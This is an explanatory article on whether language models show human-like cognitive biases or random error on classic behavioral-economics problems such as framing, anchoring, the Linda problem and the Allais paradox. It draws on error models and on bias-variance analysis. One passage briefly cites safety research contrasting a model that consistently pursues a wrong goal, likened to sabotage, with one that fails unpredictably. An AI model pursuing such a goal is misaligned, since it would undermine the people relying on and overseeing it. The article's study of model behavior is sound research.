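# Human-like cognitive biases or incoherent answers? Language models on behavioral-economics tasks

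## The classic problems and the possible explanations of a wrong answer

Behavioral economics compares the choices people make with the choices that theories of rationality require. Much of its early evidence came from short written problems that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in the 1970s and 1980s. On these problems, most people break a rule of probability or contradict themselves. For several years, researchers have also been giving the problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to *CogBias* (2026), Jones and Steinhardt reported human-like biases in language models in 2022, and Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on a series of classic experiments in 2023.

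Later results conflict, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) lists some examples. One group found that an irrelevant number in the prompt had less influence on larger models and on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Another group found that stronger GPT models still followed the number after being instructed to ignore it. Two groups found opposite effects when they tested whether models favor the status quo. The models may simply differ, but some of these answers may not come from a bias at all.

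Psychologists disagree about the term "cognitive bias". *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) quotes an encyclopedia that defines it as a systematic error common to all human beings. The paper also records the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many biases are useful rules of thumb applied in a setting that does not suit them. Both sides accept that the errors are systematic, which is what matters for models. A *systematic bias* is a departure from a stated standard of rational choice that keeps its direction across repeats, rewordings and formats. It is a *human-like bias* if people depart in the same direction on the same problem. The size of the departure relative to people's is a separate question.

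### Framing, anchoring and Linda

Suppose a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Program A saves 200 of them for certain. Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 152 students this choice, and 72 percent took the sure option. Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described in deaths. Under the first program, 400 people die for certain. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 people do. Only 22 percent of this group took the sure option, even though the two groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

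The standard here is that a preference should not change when only the description does. A person who takes the sure option in both versions of the disease problem meets it, and so does a person who gambles in both. So no single answer is wrong, whether it comes from a student or a model. The error is to choose differently in the two versions.

Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary starting number on an estimate. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among subjects who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. The anchors differed by 55 points and the median estimates by 20, a ratio of about 0.36. Paying subjects for accuracy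 did not reduce the effect. The wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so it should not affect a rational estimate.

That standard depends on people knowing that the number is random. A number from a reliable source is evidence, so moving toward it is sensible. This is a difficulty with language model prompts, where the anchor is just more text. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* addresses it by presenting the same numbers once as the output of a random generator and once as coming from a reliable source.

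The third problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Which is more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

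In the original experiment, 85 percent of 142 undergraduates chose the second statement anyway. This is the conjunction fallacy, and one answer is enough to break the rule, unlike in the disease problem. The experimenters reversed the order of the two statements for half the students, but this made no difference.

The students' answer may be defensible, because "bank teller" can sound like "bank teller and not a feminist" when it appears next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". When the experimenters asked a new group for separate probability ratings, which removes most of the reason for that reading, 82 percent still rated the conjunction higher. The figure fell to 57 percent when the first statement described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. It was 56 percent when students chose which statement to bet on, and 36 percent among graduate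 students who had taken several statistics courses and used the rating scale. Because the human rate varies this much, any claim that a model commits the fallacy as often as people do needs to specify which people and which version of the problem.

### The Allais paradox

The usual standard for choices between gambles is expected utility. A chooser attaches a number u, the utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome, and adds up:

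U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In expected utility theory, the rational choice is the gamble with the highest expected utility. People can assign different utilities to the same outcomes, so a cautious chooser and a bold one can both satisfy the theory.

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais found a pair of questions that many people answer in a way that doesn't fit expected utility theory, no matter what utilities they assign to the outcomes. His amounts were in francs, which later experimenters changed to dollars.

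- Question 1: $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Question 2: an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million (and otherwise nothing).

A chooser who prefers the sure million in question 1 has utilities such that

u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.89·u($1M) + 0.01·u($0)

Taking 0.89·u($1M) from both sides leaves

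0.11·u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.01·u($0)

Now take a chooser who prefers the 11% chance in question 2:

0.11·u($1M) + 0.89·u($0) > 0.10·u($5M) + 0.90·u($0)

Subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides gives the same inequality as before, so under the theory, anyone who has one preference must also have the other. If nothing has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, the inequality holds only if $5 million has a utility below 1.1. That is extreme caution, but the theory permits it as long as the same chooser also takes the 11% chance.

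The algebra is easier to see with a bag of 100 numbered balls. Balls 12 to 100 pay $1 million in question 1 and nothing in question 2, whichever option one picks. In both questions, the options differ only on balls 1 to 11, where one option pays $1 million on all eleven and the other pays $5 million on ten of them and nothing on the last. Under the independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, should not change which is better.

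About 65 percent of the colleagues and students Allais asked switched, taking the sure amount in the first question and the larger, less likely prize in the second, according to an account by the economist Bertrand Munier quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022). Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, made the same choices. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern with modest sums of Israeli money. There, 82 percent of 72 respondents preferred a sure 2,400 to a gamble that mostly paid 2,400 or 2,500, 83 percent chose the riskier option in the matching second question, and 61 percent did both.

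A pair of answers can violate the theory in two ways. The usual violation is choosing the sure million and then the 10% chance of $5 million. The reverse violation is choosing the gamble and then the 11% chance of $1 million. Conlisk tested the dollar version on 236 people in 1989 and got the following results for the four possible pairs of answers.

| Question 1 | Question 2 | Expected utility | Conlisk's respondents | If every choice were a coin flip |
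| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure $1M | 11% of $1M | consistent | 7.6% | 25% |
| Gamble | 10% of $5M | consistent | 41.9% | 25% |
| Sure $1M | 10% of $5M | usual violation | 43.6% | 25% |
| Gamble | 11% of $1M | reverse violation | 6.8% | 25% |

About half of these people violated expected utility, as would be expected if they had chosen by tossing coins. But the usual violation was more than six times as common as the reverse, which coin tossing cannot easily explain.

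The Allais paradox is a fragile finding even in people, according to Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, they reanalyzed 83 experiments with 9,152 observations, including Conlisk's. The paradox tends to appear when the prizes are hypothetical and very large, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. It tends to reverse when the risky option takes probability from the middle prize and splits it evenly between the best and worst outcomes. In nine experiments, the reanalysis could not rule out that people had chosen at random. A model that shows the reverse violation might therefore be choosing as people do when given the same prizes and probabilities.

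Some scholars also dispute that the usual answer is a mistake. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues from the historical record that Allais never meant his example to demonstrate human error. Allais thought a prudent and perfectly rational person could choose this way, and that expected utility theory was at fault. Some psychologists also defend the usual Linda answer, arguing that people interpret the question as they would in ordinary conversation and that their answer is reasonable on that reading. Their defense concerns how people understand the question, whereas Allais objected to the standard itself. The Allais answers depart from the standard of expected utility, but calling them irrational takes a further argument.

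### How a model arrives at an answer

Unlike a person filling in a questionnaire, who usually answers each problem once, a language model can answer the same problem a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, and its answers may differ.

The reason lies in how it produces text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

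pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. Suppose a prompt asks for a single letter, "A" scores 1 higher than "B", and every other token has negligible probability. The model then answers "A" in 73 percent of runs at temperature 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. An option's *choice share* is the fraction of repeated runs in which the model picks it, and this figure means little without the temperature.

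At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so repeated runs give the same answer even when the model barely favors it (hosted models can still vary slightly because of rounding in the arithmetic). A lead of 0.01 and a lead of 10 both produce "A" every time, although a trivial change to the prompt could reverse the smaller lead. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, chance enters earlier. A different word in the second sentence can change the rest of the argument, and the final letter may be nearly certain given whichever argument the model wrote.

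Experimenters therefore repeat their prompts, but often only ten times. A model that is equally likely to choose either of two options will still split 7 to 3, or more unevenly, in about a third of batches of ten.

### Six explanations

If a model gives a wrong answer to one of these problems, or two inconsistent answers, there are at least six possible explanations. More than one can be true of the same model.

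The familiar explanation of a wrong answer is a human-like bias. If the model has one, it should err in the same direction as people do on the same problem, and keep doing so when the experimenter reruns the prompt, rewords it or reorders the options. Anchoring is a good candidate. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short decision problems, five for each of six biases, and ran every version ten times at temperature 1. The anchoring effect was large and in the same direction as in people.

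On the framing items in the same experiment, by contrast, all seven models leaned against the human direction. The reversal was statistically reliable, even though it rested on five items. This fits the second possible explanation, a systematic bias that is not human-like, which predicts errors as stable as a person's but in a different direction. However, Kraishan took the human direction from an existing benchmark's coding of each item and did not put the same questions to people, and the Allais experiments show how much the human direction can depend on an item's details.

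*Sampling noise* is variation in the answers when exactly the same prompt runs again. In its simplest form, it should produce errors in both directions, for instance both Allais violations equally often. Noise can also produce lopsided errors under a suitable error model, which is a statistical account of how a fixed preference and random error together produce choices. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, ran twelve reasoning tasks ten times each on seven models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. The same model would answer a task correctly on one run and illogically on another. Most of the wrong answers also differed from the typical human error. GPT-3.5, for example, gave the human error in 22 percent of its responses and some other wrong answer in 44 percent. Those models are long out of date, but it is still right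 to measure whether an error is stable and whether it is human.

A model may also answer consistently when a problem is repeated but change its answer when the problem is reworded without being altered. If this *wording sensitivity* explains a supposed bias, the bias should appear with some paraphrases and not others. Binz and Schulz found this sensitivity in GPT-3, whose performance dropped sharply after small changes to the tasks. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute the drop to GPT-3 having probably seen the original tasks in training, which complicates tests that use any problem as famous as the Linda problem.

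Another possible explanation is a *format artifact*, an apparent preference that comes from the order of the options, their labels or the required form of answer. If this is the cause, the model's choice follows the position or the letter, so a model that chose the sure option in the disease problem will choose the gamble once the two programs are swapped. Kahneman and Tversky already guarded against this with human subjects by printing each problem in two versions with the left and right options exchanged. The general remedy is counterbalancing, or showing every option in every position and under every label equally often.

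The last possible explanation gets less attention. A model learns from the writing of many people, and each run might express one coherent set of preferences while different runs express different sets. Suppose a model is cautious in half its runs, always taking the sure million and the 11% chance, and bold in the other half. No run violates expected utility. But an experimenter who asks the two Allais questions in separate runs and pairs up the answers will find the usual violation a quarter of the time and the reverse violation a quarter of the time, just as if the model had answered at random. If this explanation is right, the contradictions should vanish when the model answers both questions within one run.

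Mixtures can even produce circular preferences. If a third of runs rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of runs. But a mixture of expected-utility orderings cannot change the choice share between the two Allais questions, because every run that takes the sure million also takes the 11% chance. Conlisk's respondents took the sure million 51 percent of the time and the 11% chance only 14 percent of the time. A similar shift in a model's answers would count against the mixture explanation, unless the wording of the question changes which ordering the model draws.

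### Why the difference matters

If a model follows a stable rule, even a bad one, people can predict its answers in cases nobody has tried. For example, if its estimates always move about a third of the way toward an anchor, a user who knows the anchor can correct for it, and an opponent can use the same pattern to exploit the model. Random errors can't be corrected or exploited this way, but a user can reduce them simply by asking many times and taking the average or the majority answer. Repeated asking doesn't remove a bias, because the answers share it.

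Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give this division a mathematical form and apply it to AI failures in general. They split a model's error in two:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to settle on one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to give different answers from run to run. Researchers have estimated both from at least 30 runs per question and found that the longer models reason, the larger the share of their error that comes from variance. The distinction matters to them for safety, because a model that consistently pursues a wrong goal calls for different precautions than one that fails unpredictably, much as preventing sabotage differs from preventing industrial accidents.

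Applying the formula to the classic problems takes some care. It measures error from a correct answer, and the disease problem has none, so an experimenter has to measure the shift in choices between its two versions instead. If the experimenter reruns one fixed prompt, a model's tendency to choose option "A" or favor a particular phrase affects every run and counts as bias, so it looks like a settled preference. It counts as variance only if the experimenter also varies the order and wording. An auditor who has seen a model choose sensibly in a hundred prompts faces the same problem, and can infer something about the next choice only if the earlier ones came from a rule that will still hold under the next prompt.

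## How random error can imitate a bias

People also give different answers to a repeated question. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Each pair appeared eleven times, interspersed with other pairs, and the two gambles switched sides of the screen. On the twelve pairs that tested expected utility, a student gave the same answer all eleven times in 42 percent of cases, and every student was inconsistent on at least one pair. If the errors were independent, students went against their own usual choice at least 7.5 percent of the time, and two answers to the same question differed at least 14 percent of the time.

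Moral choices vary too. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave 52 people the same six scenarios in every session and estimated a baseline stability of 0.86, where 1 would mean that nobody changed an answer. Stability rose as the two options became less alike. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney found that about 75 percent of observations fit noisy choice, while fewer than 15 percent fit a real taste for mixing, in which people vary their choices on purpose.

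### Errors at a fixed rate

Most experiments on the classic problems ask each question once, so a slip and a contradictory preference look the same in the data. In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Camerer and Harless (1994) objected that the usual tests counted the answers that fit a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. They used a *constant-error model*, in which a chooser has a fixed preference on every question but picks the other option by mistake with probability e. They then looked for the preferences and error rate that made the observed answers most probable.

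A chooser who obeys expected utility and prefers the sure million in the first Allais question must also prefer the 11% chance of a million in the second. Suppose such a chooser errs 20% of the time on each question. The usual violation requires a correct answer to question 1 and a mistake on question 2, which happens in 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% of pairs. The reverse violation requires a mistake and then a correct answer, which also happens in 16% of pairs.

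The balance disappears if one question is harder than the other. If the chooser errs 5 percent of the time on question 1 and 30 percent of the time on question 2, the usual violation appears in 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5 percent of pairs and the reverse in 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5 percent. The usual violation is about eight times as common as the reverse, although the chooser has no bias. With the same error rates, a bold chooser, who prefers the gamble and the 10% chance of $5 million, would produce the opposite imbalance.

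Unequal error rates can even reproduce Conlisk's lopsided results, for example if all his respondents were bold, answered question 1 by tossing a coin and erred 14 percent of the time on question 2.

| Pair of answers | Cautious, errors of 20% and 20% | Cautious, errors of 5% and 30% | Bold, errors of 50% and 14% | Conlisk's respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure $1M, then 11% of $1M | 64% | 66.5% | 7% | 7.6% |
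| Gamble, then 10% of $5M | 4% | 1.5% | 43% | 41.9% |
| Usual violation | 16% | 28.5% | 43% | 43.6% |
| Reverse violation | 16% | 3.5% | 7% | 6.8% |

The fit is close because the respondents' answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. Of those who took the sure million, 15% then took the 11% chance, compared with 14% of those who took the gamble. The same table could also come from a group in which many people really have the preferences that Allais described. Asking everyone question 1 again would help separate the two explanations, because about half would change their answer if they were tossing coins.

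The psychologist Michael Birnbaum built his true-and-error models on this idea. Each question has its own error rate, which researchers estimate by asking the same person the question more than once. If the error rate is e, two answers from the same person differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 32 percent implies an error rate of 20 percent. Once researchers have estimated the error rates this way, they can't freely adjust them to explain away the violations.

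### Why a majority should not flip

With error rates of 5 and 30 percent, the cautious chooser still takes the sure million 95 percent of the time and the 11% chance 70 percent of the time. In general, a chooser takes the preferred option with probability 1 − e, so errors can shrink the majority for that option but can't reverse it as long as e is below one half. If one chooser usually takes the safer option in question 1 and usually takes the riskier one in question 2, a fixed expected-utility preference with errors of this kind can't explain the choices.

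Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, recommend this as the standard test and prove that it stays valid under many models of noise. However, it misses many violations of expected utility. When they simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, the preference flipped in only 383 of 3,645 pairs of questions. A flip is therefore strong evidence against expected utility, while the absence of one is only weak evidence for it.

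The rule also applies only to a single chooser. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a group that is two-thirds cautious and one-third bold. The cautious members always choose the safer option on question 1 but choose at random on question 2, while the bold members always choose the riskier option. The safer option's share then falls from two-thirds to one-third, although everyone's preferences are consistent with expected utility.

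Even in a group, errors below 50 percent can't move the choice share by more than 50 points. If a fraction q of the members is cautious and the rest are bold, the safer option can get at most all of the cautious members and half of the bold ones in question 1, a share of q + (1 − q)/2. In question 2 it must get at least half of the cautious members, a share of q/2. The difference between these shares is one half. Conlisk's respondents moved by 37 points, which is within the limit. In the disease problem, the sure option's share fell from 72 to 22 percent, exactly 50 points. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem, the safer option fell from 82 to 17 percent, and that 65-point drop is more than any such group could produce.

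Repeated runs of a language model are more like repeated choices by one person than choices by a crowd, so a flip in the model's choice share is informative. But if preferences differ between runs, only the 50-point limit applies. Both rules also assume that mistakes are less common than correct answers. A model that always picks the first option breaks that assumption, unless the experimenter counterbalances the order of the options.

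### Noise in the values

The constant-error model makes a mistake as likely on an easy question as on a hard one. John Hey and Chris Orme proposed a different model in 1994, which Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compare with it. In Hey and Orme's model, a chooser works out the difference in value between two options, adds a random error that averages zero, and chooses according to the sign of the result. A close comparison is then easier to get wrong than a lopsided one. With one common choice of noise distribution, this becomes the *logit model*:

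P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))/s))

Here V is the value of an option and s is the scale of the noise. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes the logit model as the most widely used account of response error. The same formula turns a language model's token scores into probabilities when there are only two possible tokens, with the temperature in place of s. This shared formula does not establish whether token scores behave like the values of gambles.

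Logit noise affects answers to another of Allais's problems, the common-ratio problem, which Kahneman and Tversky made famous. They asked people to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. (The amounts were originally in Israeli pounds.) The second question is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. If winning nothing has utility 0, each option's expected utility is also divided by four, so the preferred option stays the same but its lead shrinks.

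Suppose the sure $3,000 leads by 1.2 noise units, so V(A) − V(B) = 1.2s. A logit chooser takes it 77 percent of the time. After the division, the lead falls to 0.3 units and the share falls to 57 percent, although the chooser's preferences haven't changed. If an experimenter pairs the answers, the usual violation (the sure amount, then the riskier gamble) appears in 33 percent of pairs and the reverse in 13 percent.

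Kahneman and Tversky's subjects shifted further than a single logit chooser would. In the first question, 80 percent took the sure amount, and in the second, 65 percent took the riskier gamble. A logit chooser who took the sure amount 80 percent of the time would have taken the safer gamble 59 percent of the time, but only 35 percent of the subjects took it.

Logit noise does not have this effect on the Allais questions about millions. The options differ in expected utility by the same amount in both questions, so a logit chooser with a constant noise scale would split its choices the same way in both. Error could explain the drop from 51 to 14 percent among Conlisk's respondents only if question 1 were much noisier than question 2.

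In a *random-preference model*, the chooser draws a utility function at random for each choice and then follows it without error, as a language model might if it were cautious in some runs and bold in others. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, similarly distinguish between a language model that has one ordering with errors and one that has a mixture of orderings. In the common-ratio problem, every utility function that favors the sure $3,000 also favors the 25% chance of it, so if 77 percent of choices are for the first, 77 percent should also be for the second. If this is the right model, any reliable change in that share counts against expected utility, even if the majority choice stays the same.

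How much evidence there is against expected utility therefore depends on the error model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid favor random preferences, because logit-style additive noise can sometimes lead people to choose even a plainly worse option. In their example, a chooser assigns utility 8 to $10 and 12 to $30, with noise between −1 and 1 on each option. This chooser never takes a certain $10 over a 90% chance of $30. If both chances are divided by four, however, the chooser takes the $10 option 21 percent of the time. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues emphasize that many experiments have found that people make fewer errors when the options are further apart in value, which favors additive noise.

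Carbone and Hey tried to settle a related dispute with data from 80 people who had answered 100 questions on two separate days. They fitted nine theories of preference to each person, once with constant errors and once with additive noise. Constant errors generally fit better, but additive noise was clearly better for many people. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one error model for everybody would be seriously misleading.

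### Asking for amounts instead of choices

Since noise can distort comparisons between choices, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to state amounts instead. In the example above, a participant would name the *certainty equivalent* of an 80% chance of $4,000, which is the sure amount they consider just as good. They would also name the amount for which a 25% chance of winning it is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. Noise will change both, but under common assumptions it should not make one systematically larger. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* reports no systematic difference among 900 participants. It also uses the same people's choices to show that noise can generate the common-ratio effect without any underlying preference for it.

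Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise can bias the stated amounts as well. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of money and the correct answer to both questions is $100, which has utility 10. If noise moves the utility in the first question up or down by 2, this person states $144 or $64, an average of $104. The second question divides the probabilities by four, which makes the same noise four times as large relative to the utilities. The utility becomes 18 or 2, and the person states $324 or $4, an average of $164. Noise that is symmetric in utility therefore raises the average dollar amount, and raises it more in the second question, which looks like a common-ratio effect.

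McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the standard case, where people dislike risk and the noise is the same in both questions, the noise biases the averages toward finding the effect, so it can't explain why they found none. They also used a second test, which counts only how often each amount is the larger one. In the square-root example with independent errors, each is larger half the time, as it should be. But this test depends on the errors being symmetric, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doubt that they are. A condition that symmetric noise would guarantee failed for 10.5 percent of the choices in their experiment, and for between 23 and 43 percent in three earlier data sets.

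### What is left of the human effects

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found another way to separate preference from noise, using response times. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the researchers checked, for every time limit, whether a student had chosen option A within that limit at least as often as option B. If so, and if the student chose A more often within at least one limit, then every model in a very broad class implies that the student prefers A, whatever the shape of the noise. The method is inconclusive when A was chosen more often within some limits and B within others, but it identified a preference in 89 percent of cases.

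The common-ratio effect remained strong in this test. In the three sets of questions, 9, 12 and 14 percent of students preferred the riskier option when the other was a sure amount. After the researchers scaled the probabilities down, 61, 65 and 52 percent did. The Allais effect was weaker. The share preferring the riskier option rose from 37 to 52 percent in one set and from 34 to 53 percent in another, but did not rise in the third. The method also identified a preference more often when one option was a sure amount, which suggests that those questions are less noisy than the others. This makes it harder to believe that Conlisk's respondents were choosing at random when one option was a sure million.

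Older experiments also show more than random error. *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, a reanalysis by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, found the usual effect in 59 percent of 143 experimental designs, no effect in 30 percent and the reverse in 10.5 percent. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the stricter test to the same designs, the majority choice flipped in the usual direction in 41 percent and in the opposite direction in 7 percent. These flips are not conclusive because they describe groups rather than individuals, but there is no obvious reason why random error alone would make one direction so much more common. In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, however, the two kinds of flip were equally common, at 10 percent each.

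Much of this disagreement seems to be about which questions to ask. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, gave 2,102 people questions with a much wider range of probabilities. They found both effects close to the classic numbers, in stated amounts as well as in choices. At other probabilities, the common-ratio effect was modest and the Allais effect often reversed. They attribute about half of the variation in the stated amounts to real differences in preference and the rest to noise. The response format also matters. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* found that the common-ratio effect may largely be an artifact of choosing between pairs, although other departures from expected utility remained when people ranked the options.

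Noise probably inflates the common-ratio effect, but it does not fully explain the effect found with the classic questions. The evidence for the Allais effect is weaker, and neither effect is a general feature of how people treat risk. A language model that shows no Allais effect on questions with unusual probabilities may therefore be no different from people.

### Noise in judgments of probability

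Random slips in choosing an answer can't explain the errors in the Linda problem. If the students had ranked the two statements correctly and then chosen the wrong one less than half the time, most of them would have answered correctly, but 85 percent answered incorrectly. If noise explains these errors, it has to enter earlier, when people form their estimates.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow probability theory but that the process is noisy. To judge how likely it is that someone is a bank teller, a person might recall similar people and count the bank tellers among them. Suppose the person misreads each remembered case with probability d. If the true proportion is P, the count will include the tellers read correctly and the others read wrongly, so on average

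estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d at 10 percent, a true probability of 5 percent becomes an estimate of 14 percent, and 95 percent becomes 86 percent. The errors are random, but they pull every estimate toward 50 percent, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. The formula also produces subadditivity, in which the estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than the estimate for the whole. An event with a probability of 20 percent gets an estimate of 26 percent, but if it is split into four parts of 5 percent each, the four estimates add up to 56 percent.

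Random error can produce the conjunction fallacy when it affects the conjunction more than one of its parts. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 4 percent chance that she is a feminist bank teller. With 10 percent noise on both, the average estimates are 14.0 and 13.2 percent, in the right order. But if the conjunction is slightly harder to check and has 12 percent noise, its average estimate becomes 0.76 × 4 + 12 = 15.0 percent, higher than the 14.0 percent for bank teller alone.

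Individual estimates also scatter around these averages. If a person recalls 100 cases separately for each statement, the conjunction gets the higher count 39 percent of the time when the noise is equal for both statements, and 54 percent of the time when it is slightly larger for the conjunction. For the conjunction to get the higher count 85 percent of the time, its noise would have to be about 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for the single statement.

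The theory also predicts where the errors should cancel. For any two events, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If all four estimates have the same noise, each contains an extra d, and these cancel because two estimates are added and two are subtracted. Costello and Watts analyzed two experiments and found that people's judgments came very close to what probability theory requires for expressions of this kind. That is hard to explain if people use rules of thumb that ignore probability theory. But the result also limits how much noisier conjunctions can be, because with a difference of seven points the d's would no longer cancel. Noise can plausibly account for moderate rates of the conjunction fallacy, and the Linda description probably raises the rate further. Martin Hilbert made a broader argument of the same kind in 2012, tracing eight biases,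 including conservatism and subadditivity, to noise in memory.

### Bias, variance and repeated answers

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100, and a model answers 110 in half of its runs and 130 in the other half. Its average answer is 120, so its bias is 20 and its squared bias is 400. Each answer is 10 away from the average, so the variance is 100. The formula error = bias² + variance then gives a total of 500, which is also the average of the squared errors, 10² and 30². Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*, which is 0.2 here. Averaging many answers removes the variance but leaves the bias.

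This calculation classifies errors by their effect on the average, regardless of cause. In the example with 10 percent noise, a person who gives Linda a 14 percent chance of being a bank teller, when the truth is 5 percent, has a bias of 9 points, even though the misreadings were random. Averaging a thousand repetitions would not remove it. If a language model's answers go through a similar noisy step before the final estimate, the resulting error will keep its direction from run to run and count as a systematic bias. Rerunning the prompt measures how much the answers vary, but it can't reveal noise that has already shifted all of them the same way.

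## Classic problems, in their original wording and rewritten

The simplest test for a human-like bias is to give a model textbook problems and sort its answers into correct answers, the wrong answers people usually give, and other wrong answers. Its main weakness is that the problems may have been in the model's training data, along with their solutions and descriptions of the mistakes people make.

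### Early results with OpenAI's models

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave twelve short problems to the largest version of GPT-3. They set the temperature to zero, so each problem got one fixed answer. GPT-3 solved six problems and made the usual human error on the other six. For example, it chose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem and failed all three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10.

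Small changes to the problems then produced very different answers. In one problem, the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, four cards read A, K, 4 and 7, and the subject must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, but GPT-3 gave the right answer, A and 7. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order, it chose A and K, which is neither right nor the usual error. They also garbled the other puzzle to read "the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", and GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. They concluded that the twelve problems alone could not show that GPT-3 would pass as a human subject.

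Binz and Schulz also tested GPT-3 on choices between gambles, using the probabilities it assigned to the options, which removes sampling noise. GPT-3 showed only three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had reported: its preferences changed between gains and losses, it favored guaranteed outcomes, and it gave extra weight to differences between small probabilities.

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) used 200 new problems to avoid the famous wordings. 150 followed the three patterns of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The other 50 were questions with a false assumption, like the old trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, which was actually Noah's. They tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and 455 people. The results on the 150 puzzles, in percent,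 show how the answers changed as the models improved.

| | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 Curie (mid-sized) | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 (most capable GPT-3) | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |

Curie's right answers were mostly accidental, though it seems to do better than the more capable davinci-003. Nearly all of them came on puzzles where the correct answer is the number that appears most often in the prompt, which Curie tended to repeat on every puzzle.

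The 80 percent for davinci-003 is good evidence of a human-like bias, because the problems were new and the model could not simply have memorized the wrong answers. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full after 59 days. To give the tempting answer of 30, the model had to halve the 60. But these puzzles follow only three patterns, so the result might not extend to other kinds of problem.

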